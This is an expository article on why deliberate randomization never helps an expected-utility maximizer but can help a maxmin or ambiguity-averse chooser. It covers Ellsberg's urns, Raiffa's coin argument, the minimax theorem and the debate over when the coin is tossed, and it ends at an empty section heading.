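# Deliberate randomization as a rational choice under ambiguity aversion and maximin

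## Why a coin never helps an expected-utility maximizer and can help a worst-case chooser

Deliberate randomization means letting a device with known probabilities, such as a fair coin, choose between options, and then following its choice. Game theorists recommend it against opponents who would exploit a predictable player. Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent who has no opponent, but doesn't know some fact, can also have a good reason to randomize. The answer depends on how the agent ranks options, because an agent who maximizes expected utility never gains from the coin, while one who ranks options by their worst case can strictly prefer it. Howard Raiffa used a coin in 1961 to argue against people who shun bets with unknown odds. Similar worst-case reasoning supports quantilizers, AI designs that sample among good actions instead of taking the best one.

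### Acts, states and mixtures

Suppose a patient has swallowed one of two poisons, and nobody knows which. The doctor has an antidote to each, but neither works against the other poison, and the patient can tolerate only one. Decision theorists describe such a problem with *states*, the possible facts outside the agent's control, and *acts*, options described by the payoff they give in each state. Here the payoff is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. All payoffs are in units of utility, so they already reflect how much the agent cares about each outcome and the agent's attitude to risk.

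| | Poison 1 | Poison 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Antidote A | 0 | 1 |
| Antidote B | 1 | 0 |

Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2016), in *Mixed extensions of decision problems under uncertainty*, use the same four payoffs to illustrate a point Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa made in 1957. Each antidote fails against one of the poisons, so neither guarantees any chance of recovery. If the doctor tosses a fair coin and gives A on heads and B on tails, the patient has an even chance of recovery whichever poison it was.

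Choosing between acts in this way is called *mixing*. If the coin selects act f with probability λ and act g with probability 1 − λ, the mixture λf + (1 − λ)g has the expected payoff λf(s) + (1 − λ)g(s) in state s. This notation averages over the coin within each state, as if the coin landed after the state was determined. It also assumes commitment, meaning that the agent carries out whatever the coin selects. Battigalli and colleagues argue that, given commitment, the order of the coin and the state does not matter.

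### Expected utility is linear in the mixing weights

An expected-utility maximizer has a single *prior* p, a probability distribution over the states held before any new information arrives, and values an act at E_p[f], the sum over states of p(s) times f(s). For a mixture, rearranging the sum gives

E_p[λf + (1 − λ)g] = λE_p[f] + (1 − λ)E_p[g].

The right-hand side is a weighted average of two numbers, so it cannot exceed the larger of them. The same holds for mixtures of any number of acts.

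If the doctor assigns poison 1 a probability of 0.6, antidote B has an expected utility of 0.6, antidote A has 0.4 and a fair coin has 0.5. A coin biased nine to one towards B has 0.58, which is still less than giving B outright. The antidotes tie only if the probability is exactly one half, and a coin of any bias then has the same expected utility as either antidote, so randomizing can at most break the tie.

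Risk aversion does not change this, because the agent averages utilities, not money. The result would change if the state depended on the choice, because the derivation holds p fixed whichever act the agent takes. That assumption fails when, for instance, an opponent studies the agent's habits and responds to them.

The same conclusion follows from the *independence axiom*, one of the foundations of expected utility. Under this axiom, an agent who is indifferent between f and g stays indifferent after mixing each of them half-and-half with the same third act. If the third act is g itself, the even mixture of f and g is as good as the even mixture of g with g, which is g. Justifying a strict preference for the coin therefore requires giving up independence in some form.

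### Ranking acts by their worst prior

One reason not to rely on a single probability is that it can hide how little an agent knows. Karni, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2022), in *David Schmeidler's contributions to decision theory*, recount how the economist David Schmeidler came to the problem by imagining two coins, one that has landed heads about half the time over many flips and one that nobody has tested. Symmetry suggests a probability of one half for both, but the evidence behind the two judgements is very different, and a sensible person might prefer to bet on the tested coin. An expected-utility maximizer who assigns one half to both must be indifferent between them.

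Economists use the word *ambiguity* for uncertainty that the agent does not represent by one probability distribution, and *ambiguity aversion* for preferring bets with known probabilities to comparable bets with unknown ones. *Maxmin expected utility* is a rule that accommodates both. The agent holds a set C of priors and values each act at the lowest expected utility it has under any of them:

V(f) = min over p in C of E_p[u(f)],

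where u converts outcomes into utility. The agent then chooses the act with the highest V. Statisticians and philosophers call the same rule *Γ-maximin*.

How cautious the rule is depends on C. If C contains only one prior, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If C contains every distribution over the states, V(f) is the lowest payoff in f's row of the table, because C then includes a distribution that puts all its weight on the worst state for f. Suppose instead that the doctor thinks only that the probability of poison 1 is between 0.3 and 0.7, inclusive. Antidote A is then worth 0.3, its value when that probability is 0.7, and antidote B is also worth 0.3, its value when the probability is 0.3. The fair coin is worth 0.5 under every prior in the set, so the doctor strictly prefers it to either antidote.

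The maximin rule grew out of statistics. Wald (1945), in *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk*, studied procedures that minimize the largest expected loss, which amounts to maximizing the lowest expected utility. Minimizing the largest *regret*, which Leonard Savage proposed, is a different rule. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, quote Wald's 1950 book, which recommends minimax solutions when a prior "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter". They also show which patterns of preference the maximin rule corresponds to. Economists usually date the paper to 1989, when it appeared in the *Journal of Mathematical Economics*.

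Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent's ranking of acts satisfies five axioms exactly when it fits the formula for some utility function u and some closed, convex set C. (A convex set contains every average of its members.) Three of the axioms are routine: the ranking is complete and transitive, it has no jumps, and an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. Unless the agent is indifferent between all acts, its preferences determine C uniquely.

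A fourth axiom, *certainty independence*, is a weaker form of full independence. It requires that mixing two acts with the same sure payoff, in the same proportion, never reverses their ranking. A sure payoff is the same in every state, so it cannot offset an act's low payoff in one state the way an arbitrary third act can. Gilboa and Schmeidler objected to the full axiom because it ignores this kind of hedging.

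The preference for mixing comes from Schmeidler's *uncertainty aversion* axiom, under which an agent who is indifferent between two acts ranks any mixture of them at least as high as either one. Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, interpret this as a preference for randomizing after the state is realized, since a coin flipped then evens out payoffs across states. The axiom requires only a weak preference, so expected-utility maximizers also satisfy it, because they are indifferent between the mixture and either act. The axiom alone therefore does not determine when the coin is strictly better.

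### When the coin is strictly better

The formula for V settles that. Take any prior p in C. Because expected utility under p is linear,

E_p[λf + (1 − λ)g] = λE_p[f] + (1 − λ)E_p[g] ≥ λV(f) + (1 − λ)V(g),

since neither act can fall below its own minimum. This holds for every p in C, including whichever prior is worst for the mixture, and so

V(λf + (1 − λ)g) ≥ λV(f) + (1 − λ)V(g).

A mixture is never worth less than the average of its parts. When it is worth more, it is a *hedge*.

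To find out when the two sides are equal, let p* be a prior in C that is worst for the mixture, with λ strictly between 0 and 1. The gap between the sides is

λ(E_p*[f] − V(f)) + (1 − λ)(E_p*[g] − V(g)).

Neither bracket can be negative, so the gap is zero only if both brackets are zero, that is, if p* is a worst prior for both f and g. Conversely, if some prior in C is worst for both acts, the mixture's value under that prior is the average, so the mixture's minimum cannot be higher. The gap is therefore zero exactly when the acts share a worst prior in C. If two acts are equally good and share no worst prior, every mixture of them is strictly better than either.

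The antidotes meet that condition, because A does worst when poison 1 is likely and B does worst when it is unlikely. Antidote B and a milder drug that gives a 65% chance of recovery from poison 1 and a 15% chance from poison 2 do not meet it. If the probability of poison 1 again lies between 0.3 and 0.7, both drugs do worst at 0.3, because both are less effective against poison 2. The milder drug's worst case is 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.3, the same as B's. A fair coin between the two drugs gives an 82.5% chance of recovery from poison 1 and a 7.5% chance from poison 2, so its worst case is also 0.3 × 0.825 + 0.7 × 0.075 = 0.3.

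Two acts have a common worst prior for every set C if one of them is constant, or if one act's payoffs are a positive multiple of the other's plus a constant, as with the milder drug and B. *Linearity with Multiple Priors* (1996) uses these conditions to characterize the pairs for which the worst-case value is linear. Klibanoff's *Characterizing uncertainty aversion through preference for mixtures* (2001) instead characterizes theories of uncertainty aversion by the pairs of acts for which they permit a strict preference for a mixture.

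The condition can also hold for bets on unrelated events, where one might expect a coin to provide a hedge. Suppose someone can bet that the temperature will reach 20°C in Athens or that it will in Beijing, and puts each probability between 0.3 and 0.7. If the two cities are unrelated under C, in the sense Gilboa and Schmeidler define, then C contains a prior that gives both events a probability of 0.3. Each bet on a prize of 1 is therefore worth 0.3, and so is a coin flip between them.

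When two acts are not equally good, a hedge between them may still be worse than the better act. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, works through six gambles, four of which are enough here, on the toss of a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.7. Each gamble's expected payoff is linear in that probability, so its minimum lies at one end of the interval.

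| Gamble | Payoff on heads | Payoff on tails | Expected at 0.28 | Expected at 0.7 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or nothing, on heads | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 | 1.12 |
| 4 or nothing, on tails | 0 | 4 | 2.88 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 3 or 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 | 2.28 |
| Sure payoff | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |

An even mixture of "3 or 2" with the tails gamble has a worst case of 1.95. This is above the average of the two worst cases, 1.74, but well below the 2.28 that "3 or 2" guarantees alone. The weights matter, because with probability 1/5 on the tails gamble and 4/5 on "3 or 2", the expected payoff is 2.4 on either heads or tails. Troffaes points out that this mixture is better than the sure 2.35, which the worst-case chooser would take without mixing.

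### The minimax theorem and the least favourable prior

No mixture of these gambles guarantees more than 2.4. The reason is the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. For finitely many acts and states and a closed, convex set C, it states that

max over mixtures m of (min over p in C of E_p[m]) = min over p in C of (max over acts f of E_p[f]).

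The left side is the best value the agent can guarantee. Troffaes pictures it as the solution to a game against nature, in which the agent picks a mixture and nature then picks the prior that is worst for the agent. On the right side, the prior is fixed first and the agent responds with the best act. The agent never needs a coin there, because the prior is known and expected utility is linear.

One direction of the theorem is easy to prove. For any mixture m and any prior p in C, the guaranteed value of m is at most E_p[m], which is at most the value of the best act under p, so the left side cannot exceed the right. Showing that the two sides are equal is harder, and requires that the agent be able to randomize. Without a coin, the doctor can guarantee at most 0.3, even though one antidote or the other is worth at least 0.5 under any prior in the interval. Tossing a fair coin raises the guarantee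 to 0.5.

A prior that attains the minimum on the right is a *least favourable prior*, meaning that no other prior in C makes the best the agent can achieve any lower. In the doctor's problem it gives each poison a probability of one half. Schniter (2002), in *Minimax Risk and Rule*, presents the statistical version for a choice between two hypotheses, where the rule that minimizes the largest risk is also the best rule for the least favourable prior. With infinitely many states, such a prior may not exist. Wald found conditions that ensure it does, and Lehmann (1952), in *On the Existence of Least Favorable Distributions*, showed that a much weaker condition is enough when the number of possible decisions is finite.

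The acts that the best mixture uses must all have the same value under the least favourable prior. If v is the common value of the two sides, the best mixture is worth at least v under every prior in C, and no act is worth more than v under the least favourable one. The mixture's value under that prior is a weighted average of the values of its acts. Since none of these exceeds v and their average is at least v, every act with positive weight must be worth exactly v.

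In Troffaes's example, the tails gamble is the best of the six when the probability of heads is below 0.4, and "3 or 2" is the best from 0.4 to 2/3. The value of the best gamble is lowest at 0.4, where both gambles are worth 2.4, so 0.4 is the least favourable probability. The sure payoff of 2.35 is therefore not the best option under any prior.

An expected-utility maximizer whose prior for heads was 0.4 would find the tails gamble, "3 or 2" and every mixture of them equally good, and could break the tie with a coin of any bias. The worst-case chooser has a reason to insist on mixing the tails gamble and "3 or 2" in a ratio of one to four, because only those weights secure 2.4 across the whole interval. The tails gamble alone drops to 1.20 at one end, and "3 or 2" alone drops to 2.28 at the other.

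Some sets of priors give a worst-case chooser no reason to use a coin. If the doctor learns enough to put the probability of poison 1 between 0.6 and 0.7, the least favourable prior is 0.6, at the edge of the set, and antidote B is the only best choice at that prior. A fair coin is still a hedge, since it guarantees a 0.5 chance of a cure, more than the average of the antidotes' worst cases (0.3 for A and 0.6 for B). But B alone guarantees 0.6, and any chance of giving A instead lowers that guarantee.

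## A bet on an urn of unknown composition, and Raiffa's coin

The doctor's choice between two antidotes has the same structure as a bet that economists have argued about since 1961. That year Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, described two urns that each hold 100 balls, all of them red or black. The known urn holds 50 of each colour. The unknown urn may hold any number of red balls from 0 to 100. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, he asked people to compare bets that pay $100 if a ball drawn from a given urn has a given colour, and nothing otherwise.

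Most people did not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but most preferred the known urn to the unknown one both when betting on red and when betting on black. A small minority preferred the unknown urn both times. Ellsberg tried the examples on faculty members at seminars in the late 1950s, as Zappia (2015) recounts in *Daniel Ellsberg on the Ellsberg Paradox*, but he did not run a controlled experiment.

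No single probability can account for the majority's choices. Let r be the probability of drawing red from the unknown urn. Someone who maximizes expected utility and prefers the known urn for a bet on red must think that r is below one half. If they also prefer it for a bet on black, they must think that 1 − r is below one half, which contradicts the first judgement.

The preference also did more than break ties. Ellsberg reported that many people still preferred to bet on red from the known urn when it held only 49 red balls. Showing people a small sample from the unknown urn, such as two red balls and two black, made little difference. Some people, including Leonard Savage, who had written the axioms of expected utility, wanted to keep their choices even after Ellsberg explained that they conflicted with those axioms.

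### The bets under maxmin expected utility

Suppose winning has utility 1, losing has utility 0, and the agent thinks r lies between 0.25 and 0.75. A maxmin chooser values a bet on red from the unknown urn at 0.25, its expected utility when r is 0.25. A bet on black from that urn is also worth 0.25, because black is least likely when r is 0.75. A bet on either colour from the known urn is worth 0.5. The maxmin chooser therefore makes the majority's choices and is indifferent between the colours within each urn.

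This works only because every prior in the set gives each color in the known urn a probability of one half. Ellsberg pointed out that people who compared only the lowest payoffs would be indifferent between all four bets, since any of them can pay nothing, so the older minimax rules for "complete ignorance" could not explain what he had observed.

His own rule was less pessimistic than taking the worst case over all the distributions that seem reasonable. He assumed that a person also has a best estimate of the probabilities, and some degree of confidence in it, ρ, between 0 and 1. The value of a bet is

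ρ × (expected utility under the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected utility over the reasonable distributions).

With a best estimate of one half and ρ = 1/2, a bet on red from the unknown urn is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375. For these bets, the rule is equivalent to maxmin expected utility with a smaller set of priors, in which r lies between 0.375 and 0.625. Someone who follows the rule would still bet on the known urn if it held only 38 winning balls, but would switch to the unknown urn at 37.

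### Raiffa's coin

Howard Raiffa, a statistician at Harvard, replied in the same issue of the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. Suppose that someone may bet on either colour from the unknown urn. That person can toss a fair coin, bet on red if it lands heads and bet on black if it lands tails. Now imagine that the experimenter has already drawn the ball and is hiding it. If the ball is red, the bet wins when the coin lands heads, which has a probability of one half. If the ball is black, the bet wins when the coin lands tails, which also has a probability of one half. The overall chance of winning is

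½ × r + ½ × (1 − r) = ½,

whatever the urn contains.

| Option | Chance of winning if the unknown urn yields red | Chance of winning if it yields black | Worst case for r between 0.25 and 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, unknown urn | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Black, unknown urn | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Coin between red and black, unknown urn | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Either colour, known urn | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Choosing the colour by coin toss gives the same chances as the known urn, so a free choice of colour from the unknown urn should be worth at least as much as a bet on the known one. Raiffa tried this argument on his students. According to Ellsberg (*Risk, Ambiguity and Decision*, 2001, the published version of his 1962 doctoral thesis), most students at first offered far more for a choice of colour from the known urn than from the unknown one, for example $35 against $5. After Raiffa pointed out that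 they could toss a coin, they eventually offered the same for both.

Raiffa concluded that the original preference was a mistake, and that people needed more practice in applying the axioms. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. The agent finds red and black from the unknown urn equally good.
2. A fair coin between two equally good bets is as good as either of them.
3. The coin gives the same chance of winning as the known urn.
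4. So a bet on red from the unknown urn is as good as a bet on red from the known urn.

The second step applies the independence axiom. A maxmin chooser accepts the first and third steps but rejects the second, because the bets on red and black, like the two antidotes, have no worst prior in common, so the coin is a hedge. Raiffa's argument shows that someone who prefers the known urn must give up independence, but it doesn't show that doing so is irrational, which is the point in dispute.

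One can also draw a different conclusion from Raiffa's coin, that ambiguity aversion persists as a strict preference for tossing the coin over betting on either colour directly. On this view, Raiffa gave ambiguity-averse people good advice about how to bet on the unknown urn, and they can follow it without changing their attitude to ambiguity.

The students' revised offers fit both conclusions. A student who had been persuaded to treat each colour as an even chance would offer $35 for the choice, and so would a student who still disliked betting on either colour but planned to toss the coin. Offering a bet on red alone, with no choice of colour, would distinguish the two. Ellsberg noted that Raiffa had not done this, and guessed that the students might well go back to offering about $5, since a coin cannot remove the ambiguity from a bet on a colour that somebody else has picked.

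Ellsberg had made a related point in a footnote to his 1961 article. None of his questions let people choose both a colour and an urn, and he did not tell them in advance which bets he would offer. If he had done so, he wrote, they could have tossed a coin to decide which colour to bet on, which might have affected their choices. The people whose answers he reported could not have used Raiffa's strategy, so they cannot be faulted for ignoring it.

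Raiffa's view prevailed at the time. According to Zappia, economists took the violations as a sign that people needed to learn the theory, partly because nobody had an alternative to Savage's axioms, and interest in the subject mostly faded until the 1980s.

### A known urn with 49 winning balls

In Raiffa's original version, using a coin to choose which color to bet on from the unknown urn only matches the known urn's chance of winning, so someone who has a coin and still bets on the known urn gives up nothing. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2024), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, removed this tie by changing one ball. Their known urn holds 49 white balls and 51 red, and their unknown urn holds 100 balls that are each green or yellow. The subject may bet on white from the known urn, or on green or yellow from the unknown one.

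A bet on white wins with probability 0.49. Tossing a fair coin to choose between green and yellow wins with probability 0.5, whether the ball from the unknown urn is green or yellow. The coin toss is therefore better in every state, which means that it *dominates* the bet on white. An agent who puts the probability of green between 0.4 and 0.6 values green and yellow at 0.4 each, white at 0.49 and the coin toss at 0.5. This agent tosses the coin if one is available and otherwise bets on white.

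Expected utility rules out betting on white even without a coin. If green has a probability of at least one half, a bet on green is better than a bet on white, and otherwise a bet on yellow is. So a person who bets on white without a coin violates expected utility but not maxmin expected utility. If a coin is available, betting on white violates both, as well as every other theory of ambiguity aversion under which people never choose a dominated option.

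Kuzmics and colleagues list four reasons why an ambiguity-averse person might still bet on white. The person may not think of tossing a coin, may not work out why it helps, may not have a coin, or may be unable to commit to the result and want to toss again after seeing it. To remove the last two reasons, they offered some subjects a bet in which a third party tossed the coin. Of the 54 subjects who received no further explanation, 20 still bet on white.

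Ellsberg's subjects who preferred an urn with 49 red balls, however, could not have improved their odds by tossing a coin to choose a colour, because he had fixed the colour of the bet on the unknown urn.

### Why an observer cannot rule out a single prior

The 49-ball example is an instance of the *complete class theorem*, which Abraham Wald proved in 1947. Roughly, for any decision rule that is not dominated, there is a prior under which a person maximizing expected utility could choose it. In *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions* (1951), Wald and Wolfowitz treated the case of finitely many distributions and decisions.

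The idea is easiest to see on a graph where each option is a point. The horizontal axis shows the option's chance of winning if the ball is green, and the vertical axis shows its chance if the ball is yellow. Green is the point (1, 0), yellow is (0, 1) and white is (0.49, 0.49). The agent can mix these bets to reach any point in the triangle they form. The upper edge of the triangle is the line from green to yellow, where the two chances add up to 1. White lies just below this edge, and the fair coin, at (0.5, 0.5), lies on it.

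An agent who avoids dominated options must choose a point on the edge. If the prior probability of green is p, the expected utility of a point is p times its horizontal coordinate plus (1 − p) times its vertical one. When p is one half, every point on the edge has an expected utility of 0.5 and every other point in the triangle has less. So an expected-utility maximizer with a prior of one half could have chosen any point that the agent chooses.

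The same reasoning works for any finite number of acts and states. Let M be the set of payoff vectors that the agent can reach by mixing, and let m be the agent's choice. If nothing in M is better than m in every state, then M does not overlap with the set of vectors that are better than m in every state. Both sets are convex, so a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) separates them. The slope of the boundary gives a weight for each state. None of the weights can be negative, because raising the payoff in any state leads towards the better vectors. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights form a prior p for which

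E_p[m] ≥ E_p[m′] for every m′ in M.

For a maxmin chooser, the least favourable prior does this job, because the best mixture is also a best response to that prior.

Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, applied the theorem to ambiguity aversion. ("Knightian uncertainty" is another name for ambiguity.) He showed that an agent who approaches decisions in Wald's way may have preferences that conflict with expected utility but will always choose as an expected-utility maximizer could. This holds even for Wald's own minimax rule. The agent must be able to randomize and to commit to whatever the coin selects. Without commitment, the agent may toss the coin, dislike the colour it picks and bet on white after all.

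The result limits what an experimenter can learn from choices. If people can toss coins in private and follow the toss, an ambiguity-averse person will bet on green or yellow, and either bet has an ordinary Bayesian explanation.

It does not follow that the person has a single prior or is indifferent to the coin. An expected-utility maximizer with a prior of one half loses nothing without the coin, since a bet on green is still worth 0.5. For the maxmin chooser who puts the probability of green between 0.4 and 0.6, losing the coin reduces the value of the best available bet from 0.5 to 0.49, or to 0.4 if white is also unavailable. Only the maxmin chooser would pay something to keep the coin.

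The prior that explains a choice can also vary from one problem to the next. Suppose a maxmin chooser puts the probability of green between 0.3 and 0.7. If winning on either colour has a utility of 1, the best mixture is a fair coin, and the prior that explains it gives green a probability of 1/2. If winning on green has a utility of 2 and winning on yellow still has a utility of 1, the best mixture bets on green with probability 1/3, which guarantees an expected utility of 2/3. The prior that explains this mixture gives green a probability of 1/3.

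If the chooser faces these problems separately, the coin tosses may result in a bet on green in the first and yellow in the second. No single prior fits both choices, because the first requires a probability of at least one half for green and the second requires at most one third. A chooser who plans the bets together would never make this pair of choices if both bets depend on the same draw and their utilities add up. Betting on green first and yellow second yields a total of 1 whichever colour comes up, while betting on yellow first and green second yields 2 if the ball is green and 1 if it is yellow.

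In a similar case from financial markets, an asset pays 1 if the ball is green and 0 otherwise, and a trader again puts the probability of green between 0.3 and 0.7. At a price of 0.5, buying and selling the asset both have a worst-case expected payoff of −0.2, so the trader prefers to do neither. The same is true at any price between 0.3 and 0.7. A trader with a single prior would buy below one price and sell above it, and would be willing to stay out only at that price. A single prior can therefore explain abstaining at any one price, but not across the whole range.

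Greinecker and Kuzmics (2020), in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, trace this contrast to a 1992 paper by Dow and da Costa Werlang, who assumed that traders know the price when they trade. Greinecker and Kuzmics show that the contrast disappears if traders instead submit limit orders, which are advance orders to buy or sell at specified prices. All of an ambiguity-averse trader's investments then look like those of some expected-utility maximizer. A limit order covers many possible prices in a single decision, much as the chooser in the previous example could plan both bets together.

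### Ellsberg on the value of randomization

If choices alone cannot settle whether someone values the coin, we need to ask what reasons a person could have for valuing it. Ellsberg took up this question in his thesis, where he accepted Raiffa's calculation completely. In his main example, a person values $100 at 10 units of utility and $40 at 5, and uses Ellsberg's rule with ρ = 1/2. A bet on one colour from the unknown urn is worth 3.75 units to this person, who would therefore pay less than $40 for it. The coin is worth 5 units, so the person would pay $40 to use it. Ellsberg acknowledged that this violates the independence axiom, but he did not consider that a reason to abandon the rule.

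His explanation was that people can know their chances of winning without knowing the probabilities of the events they are betting on. Tossing a coin gives no information about the urn, but it makes the chance of winning definite. Other procedures would do the same. Ellsberg said he would pay as much for a bet on red from the unknown urn as from the known urn if he knew that the person offering it had tossed a coin to choose the colour, or that somebody had filled the unknown urn by drawing at random from a large population of balls, half of them red.

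Ellsberg also connected the coin with long-run averages. He would give long odds that a large number of independent bets made with a coin would win at very nearly a specified rate. He would not do so for as many bets on red from unknown urns, because he had no definite opinion about how often they would win, not because he expected them to do worse. He claimed only that this attitude was consistent with his preference in a single bet, not that it explained that preference.

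The distinction suggested to Ellsberg why statisticians like to choose their samples at random. Savage had written that "Bayesian statistics has no formal reason to recommend randomization at all", because an ideal Bayesian would pick whichever sample promised to be most informative. He thought randomization might still help to convince other people, or to protect researchers from their own unconscious biases. Ellsberg agreed that these were good reasons but suspected there were others. A statistician unsure whether any particular sample is suitable may prefer a random one because its average performance over many similar studies is easier to predict. Ellsberg offered no data for this conjecture.

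He also recognized that the preference for the coin depends on pessimism. In his thesis he extended his rule so that a person could give weight α to the best case and 1 − α to the worst. With r between 0.25 and 0.75, a best estimate of one half and ρ = 1/2, a bet on red from the unknown urn is then worth 0.375 + 0.25α. The coin is still worth 0.5, so it is better only if α is less than one half, and a more optimistic person would rather pick a colour.

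The statistician John Pratt put a harder objection to him in private correspondence. Suppose that a fair coin decides which colour Ellsberg must bet on, and he may choose between the urns. If he waits for the coin to land, he will choose the known urn whichever colour comes up. If he has to decide beforehand, Pratt argued, it would be unreasonable to choose the unknown urn, since he is certain to regret it after the toss. Yet before the toss both plans give exactly the same chance of winning. (Pratt put all 200 balls into one urn, which makes that chance one quarter rather than one half.)

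Ellsberg agreed that the plans were equally good, but denied that he would regret choosing the unknown urn. If the coin landed heads and left him with a bet on red, he would not pay even a dollar to exchange it for the same bet on the known urn, because he would know that he had been just as likely to end up with black. He would pay for the exchange if somebody had offered him the bet on red without a coin toss. The value he places on a bet therefore depends on how he came to hold it. A maxmin chooser who ignores the toss and reevaluates the bets afterward will again value red from the unknown urn at 0.25, and will want to switch.

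## A coin tossed before the draw or after it, and whether its result is carried out

Pratt's objection concerns the time between seeing how the coin landed and seeing which ball was drawn. Raiffa's calculation leaves out this interval because it takes each possible ball in turn and finds that the coin wins half the time. But someone who sees the coin land heads holds an ordinary bet on red until the experimenter shows the ball, and the chance of winning that bet is as uncertain as it was before the toss.

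### Two decision trees

Suppose the chance r of drawing red from the unknown urn is between 0.3 and 0.7, and winning has a utility of 1. Economists call a coin toss before the draw *ex ante* randomization and a coin toss after the draw *ex post* randomization.

```
Toss before the draw

coin ─┬─ heads: bet on red ────┬─ red ball:   win
      │                        └─ black ball: lose
      └─ tails: bet on black ──┬─ red ball:   lose
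                               └─ black ball: win

Toss after the draw

ball ─┬─ red ────┬─ heads: win
      │          └─ tails: lose
      └─ black ──┬─ heads: lose
                 └─ tails: win
```

A maxmin chooser can value each tree by working back from the right. In the first tree, heads leads to a bet on red and tails to a bet on black. Each bet has a worst case of 0.3, so the average over the coin is also 0.3 and the chooser gains nothing from the toss. In the second tree, each ball leads to an even chance of winning, which is worth 0.5 whatever r is. Saito (2011), in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, used a similar pair of trees to argue that Raiffa had considered only the second.

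The trees have the same four outcomes, and for any one value of r they give the same chance of winning. They differ in whether the chooser takes the worst case before or after averaging over the coin:

- toss before the draw: λV(f) + (1 − λ)V(g)
- toss after the draw: V(λf + (1 − λ)g)

The whole benefit of a hedge is the gap between these two numbers.

We can picture the worst case as an opponent's choice of r. If the opponent must choose before the toss, no single value of r is bad for both colours, so tossing the coin is a hedge. If the opponent chooses after seeing the coin, r will be 0.3 after heads and 0.7 after tails, and mixing gains nothing. A real urn doesn't respond to a coin, but the second case fits an agent who works out the worst case again once the coin has landed.

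The order in which the chooser learns things matters, not the order in which they happen. In Raiffa's story the experimenter has already drawn the ball and is hiding it, but a person who sees heads still doesn't know the colour, and so is in the first tree. To be in the second tree, that person would have to see the ball before the toss. Nobody would toss a coin then, because they could bet on the colour they saw. So a chooser who wants the toss to come after the draw has to arrange it in advance, for instance by buying a ticket that pays on heads and red or on tails and black.

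Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, discuss such a ticket with a $10 prize. The ticket can be described as a coin toss with known odds that determines which of two ambiguous bets on the ball the holder gets, which an ambiguity-averse person should welcome. It can also be described as a draw of the ball that determines whether the holder bets on heads or tails. An ambiguous event then determines which of two bets with known odds the holder gets, which the same person might dislike. Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann's framework, which most economists use for ambiguity, permits only the first attitude, because it describes an act by the lottery it gives in each state, and the ticket gives an even chance of the prize in both states.

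Monet and Vergopoulos build a model in which the coin is tossed before the draw. After either result, the ticket is a bet on a colour, so they value it no more than a bet on red. They consider the two orders equally plausible in general and add that many decision problems don't specify the order.

An agent who will certainly follow the coin, though, has a reason to assign the toss the higher value. If the known urn holds 49 winning balls, someone who values the toss at 0.3 will bet on that urn, even though the coin dominates it. The lower value makes sense only if the agent might not follow the coin or cares about holding an ambiguous bet in the meantime.

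### Is the coin part of the state?

In the 1990s the same disagreement became a technical question about how to model the coin. In the Anscombe–Aumann framework, lotteries are part of the payoffs. Savage's framework has no built-in lotteries, so a coin has to be part of the state, which gives four states: heads and red (HR), heads and black (HB), tails and red (TR), and tails and black (TB). Eichberger and Kelsey (1996), in *Uncertainty aversion and preference for randomisation*, showed that people with non-additive beliefs may strictly prefer to randomize in the Anscombe–Aumann framework but will not in Savage's.

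Non-additive beliefs replace a probability with a *capacity* v, which gives each event a weight between 0 and 1, where the weights of red and black may add up to less than 1. For a bet that pays 1 if an event happens and 0 otherwise, the value is the weight of the event. Uncertainty aversion in Schmeidler's sense corresponds to *convexity*, which means that v(E) + v(F) ≤ v(E∩F) + v(E∪F) for any two events. Let H and T stand for heads and tails, with weights of one half each, and let red and black each have a weight of 0.3. Applying convexity twice gives

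v(E) + v(H) ≤ v(E∩H) + v(E∪H),

v(E∪H) + v(T) ≤ v(E∩T) + 1.

Adding these and cancelling gives v(E) ≤ v(E∩H) + v(E∩T). Convexity gives the reverse inequality, because heads and tails don't overlap. So v(E) = v(E∩H) + v(E∩T) for every event E.

The coin strategy wins on HR and TB, and its value is v(HR) + v(TB). If the two sides of the coin are interchangeable, HR has half the weight of red and TB has half the weight of black. The strategy is then worth 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.3, no more than a bet on either colour. Eichberger and Kelsey allow an exception for people who strictly prefer one randomizing device to another with the same probabilities.

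This capacity corresponds to a set of priors in which the chance of red may differ between heads and tails. Under one of these priors, red has a 30% chance after heads and a 70% chance after tails, so the coin picks the wrong colour 70% of the time.

Klibanoff (2001), in *Stochastically Independent Randomization and Uncertainty Aversion*, objected that such a coin is not independent of the ball. If the two are independent under every prior in the set, the strategy has an even chance of winning under each prior, as in Raiffa's calculation. A maxmin chooser then strictly prefers it, even though the coin is part of the state. Klibanoff also showed that capacities are unsuitable here, because uncertainty-averse preferences based on a capacity reduce to expected utility once the coin must be independent, whereas sets of priors still allow many kinds of ambiguity aversion.

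Klibanoff's claim is hard to dispute as a claim about the urn, since tossing a coin doesn't change the urn's contents. But independence concerns the plan as a whole, and doesn't determine how the agent will value a bet on red once the coin has landed heads.

### Giving weight to both trees

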